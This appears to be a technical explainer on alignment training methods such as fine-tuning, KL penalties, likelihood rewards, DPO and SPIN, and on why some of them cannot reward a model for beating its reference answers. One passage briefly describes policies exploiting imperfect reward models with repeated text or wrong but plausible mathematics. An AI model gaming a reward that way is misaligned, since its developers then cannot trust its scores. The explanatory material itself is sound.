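# Alignment methods that cannot reward a model for exceeding its reference answers

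## Reference answers and the question of what lies above them

After a language model has learned to predict text, its developers train it further to answer questions, follow instructions and decline harmful requests. Much of this training is called alignment, which means making a model act as its users and developers intend. Developers often do this by storing a good reply to a prompt and training the model towards it. A stored reply used as the target, or as the preferred answer, is a reference answer. The demonstrator is whoever produced it, whether one person, a team of contractors or a stronger model.

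Training on reference answers works while the new model writes worse answers than its demonstrators. Once it writes better ones, some training methods cannot reward the improvement, and others count it as an error. The outcome depends on details of the training objective that are easy to overlook because they make little difference until the model catches up.

### How a model learns from reference answers

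A language model writes an answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The model therefore defines a probability distribution over answers y to any prompt x, usually written π(y | x). Researchers call this distribution the policy, which in reinforcement learning means a rule for choosing actions. Because the policy is a distribution, the same model can give a poor reply to a prompt on one attempt and an excellent reply on the next, and training changes how often each occurs.

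The plainest way to use reference answers is supervised fine-tuning, or SFT. For each stored pair of prompt and answer, the training program computes a loss,

loss = −log π(reference answer | prompt),

and adjusts the model's parameters to make it smaller, which means making the reference answer more probable. If the policy gives the reference answer a probability of 0.5, the loss is 0.69; at 0.9 it is 0.11. Nothing in the formula measures quality. An answer outside the dataset matters only through the probability it takes away from answers inside it.

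The best-known early recipe combined this step with feedback from rankings. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired 40 contractors to write and rank answers for OpenAI's GPT-3. The team used demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts for supervised fine-tuning. The contractors then ranked the model's own outputs on some 33,000 prompts, and the team used these rankings to train a reward model, a network that scores answers by predicting how much the contractors would like them. In the last stage, the fine-tuned model answered another 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm made the high-scoring ones more probable.

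The same contractors taught the model in two ways. Santana (2025), in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, distinguishes an expert who evaluates behaviour from one who demonstrates it. The difference matters a good deal once the learner surpasses the expert, since people can often recognise a better answer than they would have written.

Most demonstrators are no longer people. Lambert (2025), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, reports that answers from stronger models are now better than what most human writers can supply at scale, except on some of the hardest reasoning problems. The open training recipe Tülu 3, for instance, starts with about a million examples, most of them from models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B. A demonstrator also does not have to be good. Imitation learning researchers usually call the source of the behaviour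 an "expert", but Gavenski, Meneguzzi and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey of Imitation Learning Methods, Environments and Metrics*, prefer "teacher" because what a teacher provides need not reflect expert knowledge.

### The KL penalty, and two meanings of "reference"

Reinforcement learning against a reward model has a well-known weakness. The reward model is only an approximation, and a policy under enough pressure will find answers that score well and are bad. Lambert's examples include repeated text, sudden switches of language, and mathematics in which the reasoning is easy to follow and the answer is badly wrong. Developers therefore usually charge the policy for moving away from a frozen copy of the model, the starting model, written π₀. The quantity to maximise becomes

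average reward − β · KL(π ‖ π₀).

KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. Here it is the average of log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) over the policy's own answers, where π is the policy and π₀ is the starting model. The penalty is this average multiplied by β, which sets how heavily drift is penalized. Suppose the starting model gives some answer with probability 0.10 and the policy now gives it with probability 0.20. Each time the policy produces that answer, the penalty is β times log 2, or about 0.69β. Answers that have become rarer contribute negative amounts, but the average is never below zero, and it is zero only if the two distributions are identical. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) used the penalty to keep a language model near its starting point, and the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning*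 (2026) still justifies it by the errors of reward models.

This objective has an exact solution, which Lambert derives. With r(x, y) for the reward, the best policy is proportional to

π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β).

The trained model's probability for each answer is the starting model's probability multiplied by a factor that grows with the reward, then rescaled so that all the probabilities sum to one. Two answers with the same reward therefore stay in the same proportion as in the starting model, however long the training runs. An answer the starting model almost never gives needs a much higher reward than other answers before it becomes common.

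Papers usually call the starting model the "reference model" or "reference policy", which is easy to confuse with reference answers. A reference answer shows the policy what to produce. The starting model is where the policy began, and it may be worse or better than the demonstrators. The penalty for moving away from the starting model doesn't depend on answer quality, so the same change in probabilities incurs the same penalty whether it moves the policy towards better answers or worse ones.

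In the usual recipe, the starting model has just been through supervised fine-tuning, so it already imitates the demonstrators. A developer can loosen that connection. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek's paper on its reasoning models, describes a run that skipped supervised fine-tuning. The team set β to only 0.001 and replaced the frozen copy with the latest policy every 400 steps, so the reference point moved as the model trained.

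### Capped objectives and matching objectives

When researchers say that reference answers limit a model, they may have either of two limits in mind.

Under a capped objective, no answer can score higher than the reference answer. One way to create such an objective is to instruct a judge (a model that scores or compares answers) to evaluate answers by their closeness to the reference. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, tested a prompt of this kind, in which the judge must choose which of two outputs is more similar to the reference. If the judge follows the instruction, an answer that improves on the reference loses to a copy of it.

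A matching objective is a claim about frequencies. Its best policy reproduces the demonstrator's whole distribution of answers, so that giving better answers more often than the demonstrator did makes the score worse. Supervised fine-tuning is the standard case, and the proof takes one line. Write d(y) for the probability that the demonstrator gives answer y. Averaged over the demonstrator's answers, the SFT loss is

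−Σ d(y) log π(y) = H(d) + KL(d ‖ π).

Training cannot change H(d), the entropy of the demonstrator's answers. The remaining term is the same KL formula as in the penalty, but it compares the policy with the demonstrator instead of the starting model. It is zero when π equals d and positive otherwise, so the loss is lowest when the policy copies the demonstrator exactly. If the demonstrator writes something excellent one time in ten, so does the ideal imitator, and a policy that does so nine times in ten has a higher loss.

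Real datasets usually store one answer per prompt, and the loss on any single prompt is lowest when the policy recites that answer. Across many prompts, and on new ones, the model can instead learn the demonstrators' general pattern of good and bad answers, which is the distribution d in the formula.

A method can have one limit without the other. Take a mathematics contest with a correct answer key, and a reward of 1 if the model's final number agrees with the key and 0 otherwise. This objective is capped because nothing scores higher than the reference answer. It is not matching, because the best policy gives the right number every time, which no human contestant does, and the reward never pushes the model towards human error rates. *DeepSeek-R1* reports a run of roughly this kind, with a further reward for putting the answer in the required format. On the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics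 competition with numerical answers, the model's accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over the training, and to 86.7% when the team took the most common answer from several attempts. That is well above the average human competitor. It does not show that the model beat the best competitors, though nothing in the reward would have prevented that. The cap does little harm here because no final number is better than the correct one, but it would matter to someone who cared about the elegance of the solution, which the reward does not measure.

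Supervised fine-tuning is the reverse case, because it is a matching method but does not rank an unusually good answer below an ordinary reference. How the loss changes an answer's probability depends on how often the demonstrator gives that answer compared with how often the policy does. If the demonstrator occasionally writes brilliant answers and the policy hardly ever does, training makes the policy write them more often.

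A reward model that learns from rankings and scores answers without seeing a reference has neither limit built in. Ouyang and colleagues shifted their reward model's scores so that the contractors' demonstrations averaged zero, and an answer the contractors liked better could score above that. How far to trust scores above zero is a separate problem, and the KL penalty is one response to it.

### Labels that record where an answer came from

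Many methods get their training signal from a source label, which records whether an answer is a reference or came from the policy, but not how good it is. A prominent example is SPIN (self-play fine-tuning), introduced by Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024) in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*. SPIN trains a model to prefer the reference answer to one that an earlier version of the model wrote for the same prompt, so the reference is always "chosen" and the model's answer always "rejected". While the model is clearly worse than the demonstrators, the source is a mostly accurate stand-in for quality, and nobody has to compare the two texts. When the model's answer is better, the label is wrong. These errors all favour the reference, so they do not cancel out as random labelling mistakes might.

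Chen and colleagues prove that their procedure settles when the model's distribution equals that of the data, and they concede in closing that a fixed, human-generated target "inherently imposes a ceiling" on the fine-tuned model. They suggest that a target that changes over time could lift this ceiling, perhaps to a superhuman level. *DeepSeek-R1* makes a similar point about training on human reasoning, with performance "inherently capped by the human-provided exemplars". Both remarks are better supported as descriptions of where the objective leads than as predictions about an actual training run, which can stop early or generalise in unexpected ways and end up somewhere else.

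The "human" answers in the SPIN experiments came from UltraChat, a collection of about 1.4 million dialogues that its makers generated with OpenAI's Turbo models. The ceiling in those experiments was therefore the level of a commercial chatbot of the time, which later models surpass. A team that uses an old dataset may be training a model that is already better than the dataset's answers. The loss curve would not show this, because under a matching objective the loss falls as the policy approaches the demonstrator, whether from below or from above.

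### A prompt with three kinds of answer

A small example makes it possible to work out what a given method does. Suppose a prompt has only three kinds of answer. A poor one has quality 4, a reference-grade one has quality 7, and a better one has quality 9. The demonstrator and two models give them with these probabilities:

| | Poor (4) | Reference-grade (7) | Better (9) | Mean quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
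| Demonstrator | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 6.9 |
| Weak model | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 5.6 |
| Strong model | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.60 | 8.05 |

The mean is the sum of each quality times its probability. For the strong model, it is 0.05 × 4 + 0.35 × 7 + 0.60 × 9 = 8.05. Quality is the mark a perfectly informed reader would give. Training does not use this mark, only the loss, label or score that the method supplies. A stored reference answer is one draw from the demonstrator's row, so it is usually a 7 and occasionally a 4 or a 9.

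The strong model in this example gives only answers that the demonstrator also gives, but it gives the better answer six times as often and the poor one half as often. A real model might also find answers that no demonstrator would have written, and the stored data offer no support for those.

The weak model scores 1.3 points below the demonstrator, so a developer has a clear reason to train it on the demonstrator's answers. The strong model scores 1.15 points above the demonstrator. Training it on the same answers could raise its share of better answers above 0.60, leave it unchanged, or lower it towards 0.10. Its 0.05 share of poor answers also matters. A method that removed those and kept the balance between the other two kinds of answer would still be worth running on the strong model, even if it rewarded a 9 no more than a 7.

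## Training that scores an answer by how well it matches the reference

Two checks show how a training method treats an answer that is better than its reference. The first is to work out which policy maximises the method's objective, since this is where long training leads. The second is to compare the better answer's score with the reference's score, to see how the method rewards a single better answer during training.

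### Supervised fine-tuning

As the KL formula showed, the best policy under supervised fine-tuning is a copy of the demonstrator's distribution. Until the model reaches that optimum, training favours answers with a high ratio d(y)/π(y), because adding a little probability to answer y raises the average log-probability of the demonstrator's answers at that rate.

For the strong model in the example, the ratio is 0.10/0.05 = 2 for poor answers, 0.80/0.35 ≈ 2.3 for reference-grade answers and 0.10/0.60 ≈ 0.17 for better ones. Training therefore shifts probability from the better answers to the reference-grade and poor ones. At the optimum, the share of better answers falls from 0.60 to 0.10, the share of poor ones doubles to 0.10, and mean quality drops from 8.05 to 6.9.

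The loss does not reveal this. On the demonstrator's answers, a perfect imitator has an average loss of 0.64, the weak model 1.01 and the strong model 1.19. A team choosing between these two models by loss on held-out reference answers would choose the weak one. A real run usually stops well before the optimum, so the figure of 6.9 shows only the direction in which training pushes the model.

### Rewards for making the reference likely

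Reference answers often come without the reasoning behind them, while current models write out their reasoning before they answer. One family of methods uses reinforcement learning to train that reasoning. The model reads the prompt and writes its reasoning. The training program then puts the reference where the model's own answer would go, and measures the probability that the model assigns to it:

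reward = log π(reference | prompt, reasoning).

Rewarding reasoning by the log-probability it gives the reference answer requires no verifier, so it works with any collection of questions and answers. But Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026) point out in *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* that the model's own answer does not appear in the formula. Suppose one line of reasoning makes the reference 90% likely, for a reward of log 0.9, or about −0.11. Another leads to a better answer but makes the reference only 5% likely, for a reward of about −3.0. The better answer adds nothing to the reward, so the reasoning behind it scores far worse than reasoning that ends at the reference.

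Removing the logarithm changes the best policy. *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduced VeriFree, which uses the probability of the reference answer as the reward. If only one text counts as correct, this equals, on average, a reward of 1 for an exact match and 0 otherwise. VeriFree's reward is less noisy because the program computes the probability of a match instead of sampling an answer and checking it.

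To apply the test, suppose that each kind of answer in the example is a single text. The log version has the same optimum as supervised fine-tuning, with mean quality 6.9. The VeriFree reward averages to Σ d(y) π(y), which is largest when the policy always gives the demonstrator's most common answer. That policy has a mean quality of 7.0, slightly better than the demonstrator's because it drops the poor answers, though it also loses the better ones. Under this reward, the strong model scores 0.345 and the weak model scores 0.415.

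Results from Kwiatkowski and colleagues fit this difference. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on MATH, a set of competition problems. When the model always took its most likely next token, the two rewards did about equally well, with 43.3% of answers correct for log probability and 44.2% for plain probability. When it sampled from its whole distribution, accuracy fell to 34.7% for log probability but only to 41.4% for plain probability, as one would expect if the logarithm leaves probability spread over more answers.

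Zhou and colleagues trained Qwen3 base models on about 61,000 questions from many subjects, chosen to have reference answers shorter than seven tokens. The largest model, with 8 billion parameters, rose from 59.8% to 67.2% on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test. The same model trained with a separate verifier reached 65.9%. On SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level questions, it rose from 31.0% to 38.0%, compared with 37.1% with the verifier. These gains are large, but there is little to gain from departing from the reference on questions with short, definite answers.

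The probability of a whole text is also sensitive to wording. Yu, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *RLPR*, give the example of a three-token reference whose first token has a probability of 0.01 in one case and 0.05 in another, perhaps because the model favours a synonym. With the other two tokens at 0.7 and 0.9, the product rises fivefold, from 0.006 to 0.032, while the mean rises only from 0.54 to 0.55. *RLPR* therefore bases the reward on the mean. It also subtracts the score the reference gets without any reasoning and sets negative results to zero, so reasoning that lowers the reference's score gets no reward.

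Their 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model averaged 53.6% over seven benchmarks, up from 40.9% before training. A model trained with a purpose-built verifier reached 52.0%, and their reproduction of VeriFree reached 49.4%. Each team found that its own method did best, so the ranking deserves some caution. Still, likelihood rewards can compete with verifiers on this sort of question. Developers still use them, and *GeneralThinker* (2026) applies the log version to a model's final answer to get a finer signal than pass or fail.

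Kwiatkowski and colleagues also trained on tasks with long answers, namely mathematical proofs and general instructions. On proofs, the VeriFree reward barely improved the Llama model because the probability of reproducing a long text exactly is close to zero. The log reward worked only as well as supervised fine-tuning, and it shortened the same model's reasoning from 474 tokens to 9. Penalties that kept the reasoning long made the results worse. The researchers measured success on these tasks by how well the trained model predicted the stored answers. A proof better than the stored one could not have raised that score, so the experiment does not show whether the model's own proofs improved.

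In *Learning to Reason for Long-Form Story Generation*, Gurung and Lapata (2025) asked people to read the results. Their model reads a summary of a novel so far, notes on its characters and a short synopsis of the next chapter, then writes a detailed plan. A frozen copy of the model uses the plan to write the chapter. The reward depends on how much the plan lowers the copy's perplexity on the real next chapter. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text, so lower is better. An improvement below 0.05% gives a reward of 0, and one of 2% or more gives the maximum of 1, with two levels in between.

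The training data were 1,004 chapters from 22 recent books. Readers who worked in creative writing preferred the trained 7-billion-parameter system's chapters, with an estimated preference probability of 76.5% over the untrained model, 64.7% over the same model with untrained plans, and 90% over supervised fine-tuning. Each comparison rests on only 20 judgements. The reward correlated only weakly with readers' preferences (0.33).

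Rewarding a model for plans that help predict a human chapter can improve its fiction. In early tests, readers almost always preferred the human chapters to the model's, so a plan that made the published chapter more likely was usually an improvement. If a model planned a better chapter than the novelist wrote, the same reward would give that plan a low score unless it also made the published text more predictable.

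### Answer keys

The cap in an exact-match reward does little harm if the key accepts every good answer and rejects every bad one, as in the mathematics contest. Suppose that, in the example, reference-grade and better answers pass and poor ones fail. A KL penalty keeps equally rewarded answers in their starting proportions. As the penalty shrinks towards zero, the poor answers disappear, and the strong model's shares of reference-grade and better answers rise from 0.35 and 0.60 to about 0.37 and 0.63. Mean quality rises from 8.05 to 8.26.

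If the key holds only the reference-grade text, the better answer earns 0, the same as the poor one, and the best policy always gives the reference, for a mean quality of 7.0. Keys that list only one of several valid answers are fairly common even in mathematics. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, used OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro to identify valid answers that were missing from the key for 9.0% of the problems in one dataset. This may do little harm when the missing answers are only other ways of writing the same value. Zhou and colleagues added equivalent answers to their maths training data and saw a slight improvement.

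Reference answers can also be wrong. BIRD is a widely used collection of questions about databases, each with a reference query in the language SQL. *SALUS* (2026) reports a manual review of 200 random tasks from BIRD's development set, which found errors in 68 (34%). After BIRD's maintainers made a round of corrections in November 2025, 47 of those tasks still had errors. Zhu and Kang checked 600 tasks from the training set and corrected 372 (62%). In medicine, *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025) reports that an automated audit flagged 279 of 1,047 answers (26.6%) in a test of medical calculations as likely errors. Some of the questions could not be answered from the patient's notes, so the right response was to decline.

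When the reference answer is wrong, a correct answer earns 0 and an answer that repeats the reference's mistake earns 1. This matters more as the model improves, because a model that answers the question correctly 40% of the time earns 0 on those attempts, while one that is correct 95% of the time earns 0 on almost every attempt.

Several earlier studies had suggested that wrong answer keys barely harm reinforcement learning, even when every key is wrong. Zhu and Kang checked the data behind one such result and found that many of the "wrong" keys were right. Removing 16.4% of the data left 12,769 problems whose keys really were wrong. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen maths model on these problems and compared it with the same model trained on correct keys. The model trained on wrong keys scored 9.0% lower on MATH-500, a sample of competition problems, and 10.0% lower on AIME problems.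 It did no better than a model rewarded only for putting its answer in the required format. When only a tenth of the keys were wrong, the loss was about 1.5%.

Natural errors were harmful too. The researchers trained five models, with 32 billion to 685 billion parameters, on the original 600 BIRD tasks and on a corrected version of those tasks. Models trained on the original tasks had 5.7% to 12.1% lower accuracy on a separately corrected test.

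In the maths experiment, the reward curve would not have revealed the problem, because the average reward during training was about two and a half times as high with wrong answer keys as with right ones. The wrong keys were mistakes the same model had made earlier, so it already tended towards them, and training strengthened that tendency.

*Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (2026) distinguishes wrong answer keys that the model sometimes produces from those it never produces. The distinction matters in algorithms like GRPO, which Zhu and Kang used. GRPO samples a group of answers to each question, then subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. If no answer matches the key, all the rewards are zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

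When Zhu and Kang used random whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 as keys, the model's accuracy fell to between 6.7% and 27.8% below its level before training, even though a key the model never matches should be harmless. Accidental matches may be one reason, because rare matches get high scores. A single match in a group of 16 scores 3.9 after the division, compared with 1.0 for each match when half the group matches.

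*Rate or Fate?* (2026) offers a more hopeful result, deriving a threshold for noisy rewards. Training improves the model if the checker rewards a larger share of correct answers than of wrong ones, and degrades it if the checker rewards a smaller share. Experiments on programming tasks with artificial noise reproduced this threshold. A checker only somewhat better than chance would then be enough to improve the model.

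But a wrong key fails the same way every time its question comes up, not at random. It rewards none of the correct answers and, if the model ever makes the same mistake as the key, some of the wrong ones. The difference is then negative for that question, however good the average over the dataset is. This may be why a correction designed for random noise did not reliably help in Zhu and Kang's experiments, even when they supplied it with the true error rate, while cleaning the key did. For some tasks, a developer can avoid the key altogether by using a program that tests answers without a stored solution.

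### Similarity scores

Exact match is useless for longer answers, so developers sometimes score the overlap with the reference instead. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) notes that such metrics are attractive because they can score each output without a new judgement.

ROUGE-L, a common measure of text overlap, finds the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, allowing gaps, and combines the fraction of each text that the sequence covers. Suppose the reference is "take the tablets with food". A copy gets the maximum score of 1. "Take the tablets without food" shares four of the reference's five words and scores 0.80. "Take the tablets with food and avoid grapefruit juice" contains the whole reference and adds a warning that matters for some drugs, but it scores only 0.71 because the extra words count against it. Training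 on this score cannot reward an answer more than a copy of the reference, and in this example it rewards a dangerous answer more than an improved one.

Gurung and Lapata's results show that such a score can be a poor measure of quality. Their trained and untrained planning systems both scored 0.11 for overlap with the real chapters, although readers tended to prefer the trained one.

### Learning which answers are correct

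Many questions have a huge number of good answers, and a model only needs to give one. In *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations*, Joshi, Li and colleagues (2025) study what a learner can achieve by trying to identify the good answers rather than reproduce the demonstrator's choices among them.

The usual theory of supervised fine-tuning assumes that the demonstrator's behaviour belongs to a small, known class of policies. For students' solutions to maths problems, that would mean modelling which solution each student would write, down to the wording. Joshi and colleagues instead assume that the true rule for scoring answers is on a known, finite list of candidate rules. They assume nothing about the demonstrator, who may choose among correct answers in any way and, in the general version, may give bad ones.

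Learning to answer correctly is easier than learning to reproduce a demonstrator's answers. In the extreme case where every answer to every question is correct, a learner can answer correctly without any data, but no amount of data would let it reproduce the demonstrator's choices over infinitely many questions.

They also show that maximising likelihood, which is what supervised fine-tuning does, can fail under their assumption. Suppose there are two candidate rules for yes-or-no questions, one that accepts only "no" and one that accepts both answers. If the first rule is true, a perfect demonstrator always says "no", which is consistent with both rules. A policy fitted by maximum likelihood may then answer "yes" to questions outside its training data and be wrong nearly every time. The proof depends on which policies the learner may choose from, so it shows that the method can fail, not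 that a language model will fail this way.

Their alternative gives each candidate rule a weight, initially 1. In the simplest case, where answers are either right or wrong and the demonstrator is always right, the learner handles each question as follows:

1. It gives the answer that has the most total weight behind it, counting every rule that accepts the answer.
2. It sees the demonstrator's answer and discards every rule that rejects it.
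3. It doubles the weight of each remaining rule that rejects the learner's own answer.

The learner never finds out whether its answer was right. The total weight still cannot grow, because the learner chose the answer with the most support and so never adds more weight in the third step than it removed in the second. Each real mistake doubles the weight of the true rule, which can never exceed the total. With 1,000 candidate rules, the learner can make at most nine mistakes, since a tenth would raise the true rule's weight to 1,024, above the total. A plain majority vote among the surviving rules can make hundreds of mistakes.

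When scores range from 0 to 1 and the demonstrator is imperfect, the learner's average score is guaranteed, with high probability, to be at least the demonstrator's minus a small error. The error shrinks as the number of demonstrations grows, and shrinks faster when the demonstrator is close to perfect. There is no practical version for language models yet. A straightforward implementation has to track every candidate rule, and the number of rules grows exponentially with the size of the network that represents them.

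The guarantee sets only a minimum, which the strong model in the example exceeds before training starts. It doesn't prevent the learner from doing better than the demonstrator, but the algorithm still treats demonstrations as evidence about what the best answer is. In the general version, a rule loses weight whenever it rates the demonstration below the best available answer. If a rule correctly gives the better answer 0.9 and the reference-grade one 0.7, it loses about 13% of its weight at the algorithm's largest step size when the learner gives the better answer and the demonstrator gives the reference-grade one. A rule that wrongly rates the reference-grade answer highest gains weight. With enough ordinary demonstrations, the learner can end up giving little weight to the rule that correctly rates its own answer higher.

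## Preference pairs in which the reference always wins

Supervised fine-tuning uses one answer per prompt. Many developers instead train on pairs, with one answer marked "chosen" and the other "rejected". The model's own answer can be marked "chosen" if someone compares the two texts and finds it better, but not if the labels are assigned by source, because the reference answer is then always marked "chosen".

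### Direct preference optimisation

The most common way to train on pairs is direct preference optimisation, or DPO, which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023. It has the same goal as reinforcement learning with a KL penalty but needs no separate reward model. The derivation starts from the exact solution to that problem, in which the best policy is proportional to π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β). Solving for the reward gives

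r(x, y) = β log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) + a term that depends only on the prompt.

Every policy therefore implies a reward, which is high for answers that the policy gives more often than the starting model did. DPO also assumes that a reader prefers answer a to answer b with probability σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) turns any number into a probability. This is the Bradley–Terry model of comparisons. The prompt's term cancels in the subtraction, so for a chosen answer w and a rejected answer l the loss is

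loss = −log σ(β log(π(w)/π₀(w)) − β log(π(l)/π₀(l))).

Before training, both logarithms are zero and the loss is log 2, or 0.69. The loss depends only on the gap between them and falls as the gap widens. With β at 0.1, the loss drops to 0.58 if the chosen answer becomes twice as likely and the rejected one a fifth as likely. The loss is the same if the chosen answer becomes 20 times as likely and the rejected one twice as likely, or if the chosen answer becomes half as likely and the rejected one a twentieth as likely. A model can therefore lower the loss while making its chosen answers less likely.

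Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, work out where DPO leads for any set of pairs, whether or not the labels fit the Bradley–Terry model. Let W(y) be the probability that answer y turns up as the chosen answer, and L(y) the probability that it turns up as the rejected one. If the two answers in a pair are independent, the best policy is proportional to

π₀(y) · (W(y) / L(y))^(1/β).

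Training favors an answer that is chosen more often than it is rejected. The answer's quality therefore matters only if it influences whoever or whatever assigns the labels.

### SPIN and its fixed point

SPIN, the self-play method of Chen and colleagues, applies almost the same loss to source labels. Each round has three steps:

1. The current policy writes an answer to every prompt in the dataset.
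2. The training program pairs each of these answers with the stored reference and marks the reference as chosen.
3. The program trains a copy of the policy on the DPO loss, with the current policy in place of π₀. The trained copy is the current policy for the next round.

Chen and colleagues write λ where DPO has β. In SPIN, the chosen answers follow the demonstrator's distribution d, while the rejected answers follow the old policy, which is also the starting point for the round. With these substitutions, the general formula becomes

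new policy ∝ old policy × (d / old policy)^(1/λ).

Chen and colleagues prove this in Theorem 5.4, assuming that the network can represent the resulting policy and that each round reaches the minimum of its loss. The formula follows from treating the loss as a classification problem. The best possible classifier scores an answer by log(d/old), the evidence that it came from the dataset rather than the old policy. SPIN builds this classifier from the policy's own probabilities, so training it to recognise the demonstrator's answers also trains the policy to produce them.

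Chen and colleagues conclude from their Theorem 5.2 that training stops only when the policy equals the demonstrator's distribution, d. The theorem shows that if the policy already equals d, no change can lower the loss, whatever the value of λ. If the policy differs from d, further training lowers the loss for at least one value of λ, but a developer may have picked a different one. Under its own assumptions, the update formula covers those other values too, since the factor (d/old)^(1/λ) leaves a policy unchanged only if the policy already matches d.

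### The strong model under SPIN

In the example from the first section, the demonstrator gives the better answer one time in ten and the strong model six times in ten. If a program draws one answer from each and always marks the demonstrator's as chosen, the label is wrong in 57.5% of pairs because the strong model's answer is better. In most of these, the model gives a 9 and the demonstrator a 7 (0.80 × 0.60 = 48% of all pairs). The two answers tie in 34.5% of pairs, and the demonstrator's is better in only 8%. When the weak model replaces the strong one, the same labelling rule is right in 49.5% of pairs and wrong in 9%, and the rest are ties.

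The score log(d/old) is the logarithm of the ratio that steers supervised fine-tuning, so it ranks the answers in the same order, with +0.69 for the strong model's poor answers, +0.83 for its reference-grade answers and −1.79 for its better ones. One exact update has these effects:

| | Poor (4) | Reference-grade (7) | Better (9) | Mean quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong model before training | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.60 | 8.05 |
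| After one round, λ = 2 | 0.08 | 0.63 | 0.29 | 7.33 |
| After one round, λ = 1 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 6.90 |
| After one round, λ = 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.89 | 0.01 | 6.72 |

At λ = 1 the model becomes a copy of the demonstrator in one step. At λ = 2 it gets there gradually, with mean quality falling to 7.33, 7.07 and 6.97 over three rounds. At λ = 0.5 it ends up worse than the demonstrator, because the update moves it away from its old behaviour and past the demonstrator's. When a model starts out worse than its demonstrator, the same overshoot can make it better than the demonstrator, which some methods exploit.

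Repeated rounds do not always converge. Taking logarithms of the update shows that each round multiplies the policy's remaining log-differences from the demonstrator by 1 − 1/λ. That factor is ½ at λ = 2 and 0 at λ = 1. At λ = 0.5 it is −1, so a second exact round would undo the first and bring the strong model back to 8.05. Below 0.5, the swings grow each round. Chen and colleagues used λ = 0.1 for most of their training, which makes the factor −9. Their runs still improved steadily, presumably because two passes over the data at a low learning rate stop far short of each round's minimum. The table therefore shows the direction in which the objective pushes a model, but is little help in predicting how far a real run will move it.

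### What SPIN achieved in 2024

Chen and colleagues started from a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model that had already undergone supervised fine-tuning on the same dataset. They found that a persistent quality gap still favored the references over the model's answers, so labeling the reference as the better answer was probably right for most pairs. For example, when asked how people in Southampton commute, the model gave precise but made-up percentages, while the reference included a disclaimer that it lacked current data and described the options in general terms.

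The model's average score on six benchmarks rose from 58.14 to 63.16 over four rounds, with successive gains of 2.66, 1.32, 0.85 and 0.19 points. Most of the improvement came from school mathematics problems, where accuracy rose from 26.8% to 39.0%, and from a test of resistance to common falsehoods, where the score rose from 43.7 to 54.9. Scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by about a point.

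A model closing in on a fixed target should improve less each round, and Chen and colleagues explain the shrinking gains this way. But they also cut the learning rate to a fifth for the last two rounds and raised λ from 0.1 to 5 in the last one, and either change would have shrunk the gains anyway. Their next experiment is better evidence of a limit. They trained the final model with ordinary DPO on about 62,000 pairs that GPT-4 had judged, and the average rose again, to 64.05. The model could still improve when SPIN had nearly stopped improving it, though the new data also brought new prompts and answers.

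### SPIN as adversarial imitation

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator*, place SPIN in an older family of methods from robotics and game playing. In adversarial imitation, a reward function learns to score the demonstrator's behaviour above the learner's, and the learner then changes its behaviour to raise its score. Their version of the objective is

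max over r, min over π of: average r on the demonstrator's answers − average r on the policy's answers − a penalty on r.

If the policy differs from the demonstrator at all, some reward function can score the demonstrator's answers higher on average. Training therefore reaches equilibrium only when the two distributions are the same. This also applies to SPIN, which has no separate reward function because the DPO substitution defines the reward in terms of the policy.

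Li and colleagues prove that SPIN with the logistic loss, the version Chen and colleagues trained, brings the policy closer to the demonstrator in every round. For λ of at least 1,

KL(d ‖ new) ≤ (1 − 1/λ) · KL(d ‖ old).

For the strong model at λ = 2, this guarantees that a divergence of 0.55 will fall by at least half in one round. The divergence actually falls to 0.11, while mean quality drops by 0.72. The guarantee doesn't cover λ below 1, which includes the value of 0.1 used in the original experiments.

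The paper also takes up the problem of wrong labels. Li and colleagues observe that on a fair number of prompts the stored answer may be no better than the model's, or partly worse. The implicit reward can then overfit to these irregular comparisons and destabilise training. Their remedy is to bound it. In their variant, SPIF, the loss pulls the quantity λ log(new/old) towards 1/c for references and towards −1/c for the policy's answers, using squared error. A further term discourages large changes between rounds. Leaving that term aside, the best reward for an answer is

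(1/c) · (d − π) / (d + π),

which always lies between −1/c and 1/c. Suppose the demonstrator gives an answer one time in ten and the policy gives it one time in a million. SPIN's ideal score for it is log(100,000), or 11.5, and would grow without limit as the answer became rarer in the policy's output. With c = 2, the value Li and colleagues used, SPIF's score cannot exceed 0.5. A few odd pairs can no longer dominate the training.

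The bound doesn't change what the training rewards. Like log(d/π), the expression (d − π)/(d + π) is positive when the demonstrator gives an answer more often than the policy does, negative when less often, and zero when the two agree. For the strong model, the bounded scores are +0.17 for poor answers, +0.20 for reference-grade ones and −0.36 for better ones. This is the same order as under SPIN's scores, with the better answers last.

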